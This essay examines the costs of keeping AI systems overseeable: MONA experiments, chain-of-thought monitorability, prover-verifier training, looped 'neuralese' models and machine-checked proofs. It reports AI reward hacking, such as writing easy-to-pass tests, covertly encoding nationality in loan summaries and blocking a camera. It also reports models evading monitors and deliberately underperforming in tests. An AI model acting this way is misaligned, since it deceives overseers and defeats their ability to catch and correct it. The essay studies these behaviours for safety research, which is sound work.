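Christiano's approval-directed agent, Arthur, could do no better than the judgement of his overseer, Hugh, allowed. Farquhar and colleagues make this limit more precise. They prove that a system that optimizes one step at a time behaves as well as the best possible system if the overseer's forecasts are perfect, and does at least as well as the overseer herself would if the forecasts accurately describe how well she would do after each action.

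A chess player may overlook a strong move but recognise it when someone suggests it. Suppose the move she would choose gives her a 50% chance of winning. The system considers every legal move and finds one that would give her a 60% chance. MONA rewards that move more, and this can happen again on every later turn. So the system can beat its overseer while relying entirely on her evaluations.

This result makes process-based supervision more competitive than pure imitation, at least in theory. But it requires accurate forecasts of what would happen after every action, including actions the overseer would never have considered. A player who mistakes a brilliant sacrifice for a blunder will give it a low score. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a mistake to top players, who understood how good it was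 only after the game. The researchers say a system trained with MONA would be very unlikely to find such a move.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three artificial settings where the system could earn reward by cheating. They used the same rewards for both kinds of training and changed only whether rewards from later steps affected the training of earlier steps.

In the first setting, the programming task, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests, and a second model scored them for correctness but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The first model then wrote code and received reward when the code passed its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass, for instance by giving every test the same correct output. It received high rewards, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests.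 With MONA, it received less reward but wrote better code.

MONA's lower training score wasn't a real loss of performance, because the score was a poor measure of the code. Customers who could run the separate tests would have preferred the MONA system, but those who saw only the training score would have chosen the one that cheated. The setup was also partly artificial, in that the researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, to give it room to improve.

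In the second setting, a model assessed invented loan applications. It had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers constructed the data so that cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. A system could therefore score much higher by conveying nationality in the rewrite without the monitor detecting it.

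The model with ordinary training did so through the tone of its summaries. It wrote favourably about the finances of a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, but warned that the margin was extremely low for an English applicant with identical finances. The monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, this model's performance fell sharply, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality.

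The MONA model's performance didn't change. It scored about as well as a system can without using nationality, but lower than the unrestricted model, which cheated by using nationality in a way its overseer couldn't see. The restriction therefore reduced predictive accuracy, and a lender who cared only about repayments would have had a reason to choose the unrestricted model.

The third setting was a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, so the agent should earn only one reward. But the agent can block the camera first and then push in two boxes. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, analysed the results that Farquhar and colleagues had released for agents controlled by a neural network:

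| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect forecasts | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The intended behaviour earned about half as much reward as cheating. The forecasts came from a policy that already performed the task properly, which gave them a great advantage over forecasts from an overseer who has to work out what good behaviour looks like. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the forecasts, the agent failed more often. It could recover if training took a few more steps into account, but with too many steps, the agent began to block the camera.

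The researchers also built a fourth setting, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but never settled into it, so there was no lasting cheating for MONA to prevent. The three successful tests show what MONA can do when ordinary training finds a way to cheat, but they don't measure how often that happens in commercial systems.

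### Where the overseer's forecast comes from

How much MONA restricts the system depends greatly on how the overseer makes her forecast. In the safest version, she approves an action only if it would help her finish the task herself. This version is also the most restrictive, because she has to be able to carry out the whole plan. Farquhar and colleagues expected that it would often be better for her to judge whether the action would be useful to the system, which she could do without knowing exactly what the system would do next.

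The overseer could also consult better forecasters, such as a research team or a prediction market, in which traders bet on what will happen. Their forecasts would let the system use ideas she would not have understood alone. But in the loan task, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and predict a high score without mentioning that the system was cheating. She would then reward the trick because she trusted their prediction.

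An overseer might want to score each action by what actually happens after it. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this in the loan task by giving each summary to a separate, fixed model and scoring the summary by the quality of that model's decision. The system soon learned to write summaries whose tone revealed nationality, and the other model acted on the hints. Training one step at a time no longer prevented the cheating, because the overseer's score now depended on the result. The automatic step labels that developers use in mathematics have the same weakness, since they also come from running the task to its end.

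Realistic overseers will have to learn from limited data what to approve. Heath, an independent researcher, tried this in the camera task. He trained one simple classifier to estimate the probability of intended behaviour and another to estimate the probability of cheating, then used the difference as the reward. In his best reported run, the agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

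That looks like a huge loss in performance compared with 99.9%, but most of it may come from too little training. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. As he pointed out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Most of his results came from single runs. A longer experiment might produce a useful agent, or one that had found a flaw in the classifiers.

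Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct it, so the loss of performance wasn't worth accepting. They expected that to change once systems were capable enough to hide what they were doing.

### Byrnes's estimate of the alignment tax

Steven Byrnes expected the tax to be much larger. His *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023) assesses a version of the idea described by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. Byrnes later noted that people also call it MONA. In this version, the AI thinks with no time limit and no access to the outside world, then proposes a step. An auditor examines a small share of the proposals before anyone carries them out, and training adjusts only the thinking that led to each audited proposal.

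Byrnes thought the tax might be zero or even negative for the AI of 2023, which wasn't very good at working things out or learning from its mistakes. For AI that could transform the world, he called it "potentially infinite", meaning the restricted system might be unable to do anything significant.

Byrnes's argument depends on how strange the AI's motives would be. An employee who doesn't care about a project still knows she'll have to answer to her boss later for what happened, whereas the AI cares only about how its next proposal would look in an audit. Byrnes compares the AI to someone who believes, each time he finishes an email, that the world will end before he can send it and that his boss will judge him on the email alone.

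Suppose such an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a supplier what temperature it uses to temper the steel in its bolts. This may be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell. Even if she can see that the question is reasonable, she has to score it above a thousand or a million similar questions that wouldn't help, because the AI has no other reason to choose it.

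She could study the whole project first, but that becomes expensive as the project grows. Suppose each of n steps costs £1 to carry out, and auditing a step means redoing all the work up to that point. If she audits a random share f of the steps, the cost of auditing as a fraction of the project's cost is

f(n + 1)/2.

Auditing 1% of the steps adds about 50% to the cost of a project with 100 steps. At the same rate, auditing a project with 1,000 steps costs five times as much as the project itself. Relying on good summaries would greatly reduce the cost of auditing, but the auditor would have to know that the summaries were accurate.

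Byrnes thought the AI would be especially bad at deciding what it needs to find out. Suppose it asks to buy a $225 document on laser safety, saying it is unsure about a rule. It may already know the rule and have learned that auditors like such requests. The auditor can judge whether she would be uncertain in its place, but she can't see whether the AI is. Training therefore rewards requests for information that looks useful to her, which may not be the information the AI lacks. His third reason, which Farquhar and colleagues also give, was that the AI won't make good moves if the auditor can't understand the reasons for them.

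Byrnes offered no measurements, and his estimate assumes the kind of advanced AI he expected, which would learn mainly through trial and error and plan with a model of the world, somewhat as people do during their lives. He warned that his conclusions might not apply to systems built from language models.

Part of Byrnes's argument seems not to apply to language models. They learn from human writing how people carry out projects, so approval doesn't have to teach them every useful habit. In Farquhar and colleagues' programming task, the score for the tests ignored whether they covered the problem, yet the MONA model still wrote tests that helped it produce better code. But that task had only two steps, so it didn't include the case Byrnes expected to be hardest, in which an overseer must judge a proposal that makes sense only after months of accumulated work.

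### Whether human organisations already pay this tax

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed that requiring a supervisor to understand everything would make a system far less productive, unless the supervisor was as capable as the system. He added that people already accept this loss when they supervise one another, and that it plausibly wastes most of the potential productivity of many of the most capable people. Organisations often decide that the alternative is worse, and he thought they might decide the same about AI.

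Byrnes replied that he had never heard of a manager who worked the way process-based supervision requires. A sales manager may ask an employee to explain a few calls, but she also looks at the quarter's sales, and the employee knows it. She can let him act on a hunch about a customer and see later whether it worked. An overseer who uses MONA can't base the reward on whether the hunch worked, so she has to recognise its value beforehand. Another reader suggested a closer comparison, a teacher who marks the working in a mathematics test as well as the answer, but a teacher usually knows how to solve the problem.

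Mowshowitz's comparison with human organisations also leaves out the effect on competition. If every firm loses a third of its employees' potential output because managers have to understand their work, no firm falls behind. The comparison suggests that people can tolerate a large loss of output when every firm bears it. But a firm that imposes the same restriction on its AI loses a third of the AI's output, while a less cautious rival can choose not to impose it and lose nothing.

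## What it costs to keep an AI's reasoning readable

A developer that trains a model only on results can still read its chain of thought, the reasoning that models such as DeepSeek's R1 write out at length before answering. An overseer may be able to use this text to check steps that nobody approved during training. Unlike process-based supervision, this doesn't limit what the model can learn to what the overseer would have approved. But keeping the text readable can reduce accuracy and use more computing power, and it may rule out cheaper designs.

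### Why a model has to write things down

A language model reads and writes in tokens. Nearly every leading model uses a design called the Transformer, which passes each token through a stack of layers, each doing arithmetic on the results of the layer below. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why this design makes some reasoning visible. Information can get from a late layer back to an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A calculation with too many successive steps for one pass through the layers therefore has to go through the text.

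If a problem takes N successive steps and the model's layers can do d of them in one pass, the model needs at least N/d passes. With 1,000 steps and 100 per pass, it needs 10 passes, so it has to write down an intermediate result at least nine times. The overseer can read those notes, but the 100 steps within each pass take place in the network's activations, the numbers passed from layer to layer, which are much harder to interpret.

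The notes don't have to be in English, since a model could in principle give words private meanings. But Korbak and colleagues say models learn such strong habits from human writing that they use the text much as people would. Models also often write out reasoning they could have done without writing. An overseer can benefit from this habit but can't depend on it, because further training may remove it.

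Suppose the food wholesaler's AI advises against a new supplier. If it writes that the supplier delivered late on three of the last five Mondays, the overseer can look up the deliveries. But the AI may also have noticed a resemblance between the supplier's emails and thousands of others in its training data. It can do that in a single pass, and may write only that the supplier seems unreliable. Christiano worried most about large bodies of intuition like this. A chain of thought can show the order of a model's steps without showing why each one seemed promising.

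Overseeing an AI by reading its reasoning is most useful for long plans. Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst things an AI could do, such as sabotage it must plan and conceal, probably require extended reasoning. They leave open whether all serious harm requires it, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important decisions.

Investigators have already relied on chains of thought. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face without authorisation. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, said that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*).

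The text can also reveal whether a model suspects it is being tested, which a track record can't. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), OpenAI found that six models wrote down such a suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes it analysed from real use of Codex, its programming tool. An overseer who sees these figures has reason to give the test less weight. But a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

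### Readable, faithful and sufficient reasoning

Suppose a surveyor tells a buyer that a house needs a new roof. His report is readable if the buyer can follow it. It is faithful if it gives the reasons that led him to his conclusion. It is sufficient if it contains enough for the buyer to check that the roof needs replacing.

A surveyor whose brother sells roofs might write a clear report about cracked tiles without mentioning his brother. The report is readable but not faithful. It is still sufficient if it includes photographs that prove the tiles are beyond repair, whatever his motive. An honest surveyor who writes that the loft "felt damp" has given a faithful reason, but it gives the buyer little to check.

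Exame describes an April 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers tested whether models' written reasoning accurately reflects how they reach their answers. They gave two models hints about the answers to test questions, then looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

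The first result may understate how faithful the reasoning was. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. If half of the cases in which Claude didn't mention the hint also counted as faithful, its figure would rise from 25% to 62.5%.

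Faithfulness matters most when the overseer wants to know what a model is trying to do, and an overseer who only wants to know whether an answer is right may not need it. For example, a valid proof is enough to show that a theorem is true, even if the model found the theorem in some other way. There is no equivalent proof that a computer network is free of intruders, so its owner has more reason to care how the AI concluded that there are none.

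Reading a model's reasoning can make an overseer worse at checking it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran a simulation in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, monitored another, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's rule violations when it saw only a record of that model's actions, and 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought.

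One possible reason is that the reasoning made the violations sound acceptable. But OpenAI doesn't explain the result or give the number of cases in its system card, the published report on the model, as Exame points out. In other tests, monitors that read the reasoning caught problems they had missed when they saw only actions. These mixed results suggest that more text doesn't always improve oversight.

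### Training a model to write solutions that others can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied the tradeoff between accuracy and readability in solutions to school math problems. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family solely to reach correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible.

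Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They could reliably tell the original model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. With the trained model's solutions, they were noticeably slower and less accurate. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking was most useful.

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to keep the solutions checkable. They used a large model, the prover, to write solutions and a smaller one, the verifier, to judge them. Training went through several rounds:

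1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for convincing solutions that are wrong.
3. A new round begins, and the verifier trains on a mixture that includes the latest solutions of both kinds.

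The sneaky role gives the verifier practice with misleading arguments. In the version that worked best, the researchers took the verifier's score for each solution and subtracted the average score for that batch. Call the difference V′. In the helpful role,

reward = V′ if V′ is above zero and the answer is right

reward = −V′ if V′ is above zero and the answer is wrong

reward = −1 if V′ is zero or below.

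Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 3, 1, 0 and −4, which average zero. The first earns 3 if it is right, and the second earns −1 if it is wrong. The other two earn −1 even if they are right. This discourages the prover from giving correct solutions that don't convince the verifier, just as a system restricted by oversight has to avoid good actions that its overseer can't follow.

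Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors checked its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, it was substantially more accurate than the original model, and its solutions were as easy to check. But it was less accurate than the model trained only on correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

The result also depended on how much weaker the verifier was. The method worked when the verifier had been trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the prover. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. With equal computing power, the prover performed well, but its solutions were still hard to follow. The researchers couldn't rule out that better settings would have fixed both cases. If better settings wouldn't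 have helped, then training a system to convince a weaker verifier doesn't always make it checkable.

The experiment is now a few years old, and it used problems whose answers the researchers already knew. They needed those answers to tell the verifier which convincing solutions were wrong. The experiment therefore measures what is lost by explaining checkable knowledge clearly. The loss could be greater where no clear explanation exists.

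Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model could reason in one text and prove its answer in another. The model could then reason in whatever style worked best, and only the proof would need to be readable. In mathematics, this might remove most of the disadvantage of keeping reasoning readable. But an overseer who reads only the proof can't see what the model considered along the way.

### Paying for longer reasoning

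A developer can also get more readable reasoning by choosing a different model. According to the business publication Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computation. OpenAI's researchers call a tradeoff like this, made to keep a model's behaviour open to monitoring, a monitorability tax. It is a kind of alignment tax.

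Suppose a large model uses five units of computation per token and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, while a small model uses one unit per token and needs 8,000. The large model uses 5,000 units and the small one uses 8,000, so the small model costs 60% more to run. In return, the overseer gets eight times as much text. If a firm answers ten million questions a month and the large model costs 1p per question, choosing the small model adds £60,000 to its monthly bill. Its customers also wait longer unless the small model writes at least eight times as fast.

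These figures are invented, and the real tax depends on the task. On problems that the small model can't solve at any length, the developer would have to give up performance as well as money. The extra text is also worth paying for only if somebody reads it. OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers' copies of GPT-6 Astra use tools, and this uses significant compute, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

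To keep the reasoning readable, the developer also has to give up rewarding or penalising the chain of thought directly. Korbak and colleagues warn that this kind of training may make the chain of thought a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. If the developer penalises a model for writing that it intends to cheat, the model may stop writing this but continue to cheat, and the overseer would lose the warning.

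Keeping an AI's reasoning readable conflicts with process-based supervision, which rewards the reasoning directly. An overseer who wants to use the chain of thought as evidence should avoid rewarding the model for making it look good. Korbak and colleagues say developers might still accept a small loss of monitorability if process-based supervision made a model much better aligned.

OpenAI tries to keep the graders that set rewards from scoring the chain of thought, but at one point it accidentally let them do so. It investigated and concluded that the accident was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found the evidence fairly reassuring and estimated that it removed 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

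Readable reasoning can also help competitors, who can train smaller models on a larger model's output, a practice known as distillation. Kahn notes that obscuring part of the reasoning makes this harder. A developer can avoid most of this problem by reading the chain of thought internally and withholding it from customers, but customers then have to rely on the developer's monitoring.

### Reasoning without words

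Putting reasoning into words limits how much information each step can carry. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, whereas the activations behind it may consist of thousands of numbers. Researchers have therefore tried to let models reason for longer in their internal states. In Coconut, a 2024 design, the model uses an internal state as its next input without first turning it into a word.

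Looped Transformers, also called recurrent-depth models, send information through the same block of layers several times before the model writes a token. Take a model with 80 layers that goes through 20 of them four times. Each token then gets

60 + (4 × 20) = 140 layers of processing,

although the developer has to store only 80. The model can do more successive steps per pass, so it doesn't need to write as many notes. People sometimes call these unwritten intermediate results "neuralese".

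Kahn reports that studies have found looped Transformers matching standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. A firm with a large computing bill would find even a 50% saving hard to ignore. But these studies don't establish how much a leading commercial model would save. Keeping reasoning readable also doesn't require giving up the whole saving, because a model that loops only a little may still write down most of its reasoning.

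In early September 2026, *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used this method in part of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, thought this might be the field's most damaging setback yet, if the report was accurate. In response, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, didn't deny that Astra used recurrence. He said the depth of its computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model that couldn't do much in a single pass.

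In the earlier example, a model that did 100 steps per pass had to write at least nine notes to finish 1,000 steps. At 200 steps per pass, it would need five passes and at least four notes. Doubling the depth therefore leaves a long plan partly visible but hides any calculation of 100 to 200 steps that the model previously had to write down. Pachocki's figure suggests that Astra still needs its chain of thought for difficult problems, but overseers may no longer be able to see its reasoning on some of the easier ones.

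Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. If one looped model is slightly cheaper than its rivals, a competitor has a reason to loop a few more layers or repeat them more often, and a small loss of readability can become a large one.

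By October, Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* had described a recent architectural change at OpenAI that lets models compute for longer before writing each token. The change seemed to make the models more capable and possibly less transparent. At least one leading developer therefore appears to have adopted a limited form of reasoning in internal states. Pachocki had earlier co-authored a paper with Korbak that, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, asked developers to report changes like this.

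### The decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

When OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported in its safety overview that monitorability had decreased relative to the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It called preserving monitorability a core goal of its research. The system card describes the decrease as "substantial", according to The Stack, a technology news site.

Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it wrote there. OpenAI tested this control by asking models to change their reasoning text in particular ways while working on a task. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Six months earlier, OpenAI had published a post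 titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

It is a bad sign if a model can freely change its notes and still solve a problem, because a model that needs its notes can't do this. A child who has to count on her fingers can't wave at the same time. If she can wave and still get the sum right, her teacher can no longer tell from her fingers how she is doing it.

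When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. The company took this as a sign that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits Korbak's explanation of why models have to write out long calculations.

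These tests show what Astra can do when someone tells it to hide, and OpenAI says Astra is otherwise better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. But fewer flags are hard to interpret when the model has also become harder to monitor. A model that misbehaves 100 times gets 80 flags if its monitor catches 80% of cases, but only 40 if the monitor catches 40%. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so better behaviour may well explain much of the difference.

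In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the causes of the decline in monitorability by measuring how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control one when they have it. Models reasoned better without a chain of thought when they had lower perplexity, meaning they were better at predicting the next token after their initial training. Some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their chains of thought. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor by reading their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

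If they are right, refusing to use looped layers would prevent only part of the overseers' loss. A developer that wanted to prevent the rest might have to accept a less capable model, because better prediction is a large part of what makes a new model worth building. Pachocki had already said that monitoring could become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. The monitorability tax would then rise with each generation, even for a developer whose methods stayed the same.

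Inc. Russia reports that in separate tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no more successful at evading monitors. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic interpretation. Models may be able to control their reasoning without using that ability to evade monitors, or without using it well.

Later evidence still suggests that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's next system card, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded this kind of monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to have little value soon in the cases that matter most, although he accepts that monitors can still catch some sabotage attempts when they see both reasoning and actions. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026)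 reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in the institute's own pre-release tests. Pachocki also expects current methods of auditing models to get worse, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

### Training reasoning to be informative again

Developers may be able to recover some of the monitorability they have lost. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check sometimes makes reasoning more monitorable without anyone aiming for it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe how to aim for it deliberately, by adding a final stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output.

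They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the chain of thought and Y is the output, then

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output beforehand and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the text. Suppose a model is equally likely to approve or reject a loan, which is one bit of uncertainty. If a reader of its reasoning can predict the decision with 90% accuracy in either case, about 0.47 bits remain, so the text has supplied 0.53. If the reasoning is so vague that the reader still has to guess, it has supplied nothing.

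The method doesn't need a monitor to score the reasoning or a person to label it as good or bad, so it avoids rewarding the model for reasoning that merely looks innocent. Bakker and Anwar tried it on models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for three reasons, including training to shorten it and training against a monitor. The method improved monitorability in every case. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that it also helped monitors predict how models whose reasoning had not become harder to monitor would behave on three safety benchmarks.

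The method is promising for catching misconduct because an overseer who can predict a harmful output may be able to stop it. It may help much less with uncheckable knowledge. If a model writes "the new supplier looks better, so I'll choose it," the wholesaler's overseer can predict the decision but still can't tell whether the new supplier is better.

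## Whether better-equipped overseers can close the gap

The food wholesaler's overseer may be unable to tell today whether a new supplier is better, but she might be able to next year, with better tools and an AI assistant of her own. One reply to Christiano is that knowledge is only temporarily uncheckable, so the advantage of systems that act on it is temporary too. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, people can learn ideas from machines, and the progress that gives AI systems obscure knowledge also gives overseers more capable help.

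### Checking and finding

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,633. She could divide 8,633 by each prime number in turn, and would succeed on the 24th attempt, with 89. If an AI tells her that the answer is 89 × 97, she can check it with one multiplication, without knowing how the AI found it.

Other claims have no quick check. Suppose an AI plans a round trip through 20 towns for a delivery driver. She can add up 20 distances to confirm that the trip is shorter than her usual one. Confirming that it is the shortest is much harder, because there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips. But she can benefit from the plan without knowing whether it is the shortest. An overseer who can recognise improvements can keep adopting them, even if she can never tell whether she has found the best action.

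This reply ought to work best in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the company's chatbot.

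Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof states the theorem precisely in code, then gives the steps that lead to it. The software checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Readers don't have to follow the idea behind the proof, but they do have to check that it adds no new axioms and doesn't use the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a gap.

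In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof checkers. Alpöge had worked with Anthropic's model Claude and admitted that he didn't yet fully understand the parts Claude had supplied. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was nonetheless 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct.

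A machine-checked proof can resemble Christiano's action X, which works for reasons the overseer can't follow, but the overseer can safely approve the proof. A proof checker also provides better evidence than a track record. Ramanujan's earlier successes were only indirect evidence about his next theorem, whereas Lean checks the proof of each theorem directly. A system restricted to machine-checked proofs could therefore use mathematics that no human understands.

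### What the proof checker leaves open

Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but somebody still has to confirm that this statement expresses the problem people wanted to solve. Hindustan Times reported in November that nobody outside Alpöge's team had yet said they had done so for the Riemann Hypothesis. This takes much less work than reading 17 million lines, but it requires a person who understands both the problem and the code.

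A Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1,

which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, but p(0) is 1. Asked to write the argument in Lean, the model quietly used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the formal proof is valid, but the written argument is still wrong.

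Something similar happened with the proof OpenAI announced in September 2026 for a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At one point, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives (rates of change) of another function. The corresponding Lean code needs five, so it proves a weaker bound. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong, and Hansen thinks the code solves the problem. OpenAI said its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

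Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team noticed the mismatch only after two weeks of detailed checking. An overseer who wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the mismatch, but a mathematician who uses the four-derivative bound in her own work would be relying on something Lean never checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical prose into code is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. No single program can solve the halting problem in every case. Their result concerns the worst cases, and in ordinary ones a careful reader can compare the code with the prose, as the team did.

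### The manuscripts without formal proofs

Only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." For results without Lean proofs, readers have to follow the argument themselves or trust the model.

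A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on the faulty construction. OpenAI also revised 14 more, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Those 17 are 2.4% of the manuscripts, but the share withdrawn or revised could end up much higher, since few people can have read many of them in a day. OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

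Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard, of Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He considered seven of them relevant and found only one that Lean had verified. Another mathematician said that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of their favourite problems.

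For a manuscript like that, checking may take much longer than finding. If an expert needs two weeks for each one, 400 manuscripts would take 800 weeks, or more than 15 years of one person's work. The model would need three hours for each, or 50 days in total. Adding experts shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the work needed to check each manuscript.

AI can also reduce the work of checking. OpenAI promised more Lean proofs as it obtained them, and with each one, mathematicians need only a short check of the theorem's statement instead of a long read through the proof. Those who accept only formal proofs may therefore be behind only for months. They also lose little by waiting, because a theorem will still be true next year.

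Few other fields have anything like Lean. A firm can formally prove that a piece of software never opens a certain file, given a precise description of the software and the machine it runs on, but not that nobody has bribed the person who holds the passwords. In medicine and materials science, no software can certify an answer that nobody can explain, so overseers still depend on experiments.

### Learning from AlphaZero

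An overseer who can't check an idea might be able to learn it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind chess program that learned by playing against itself.

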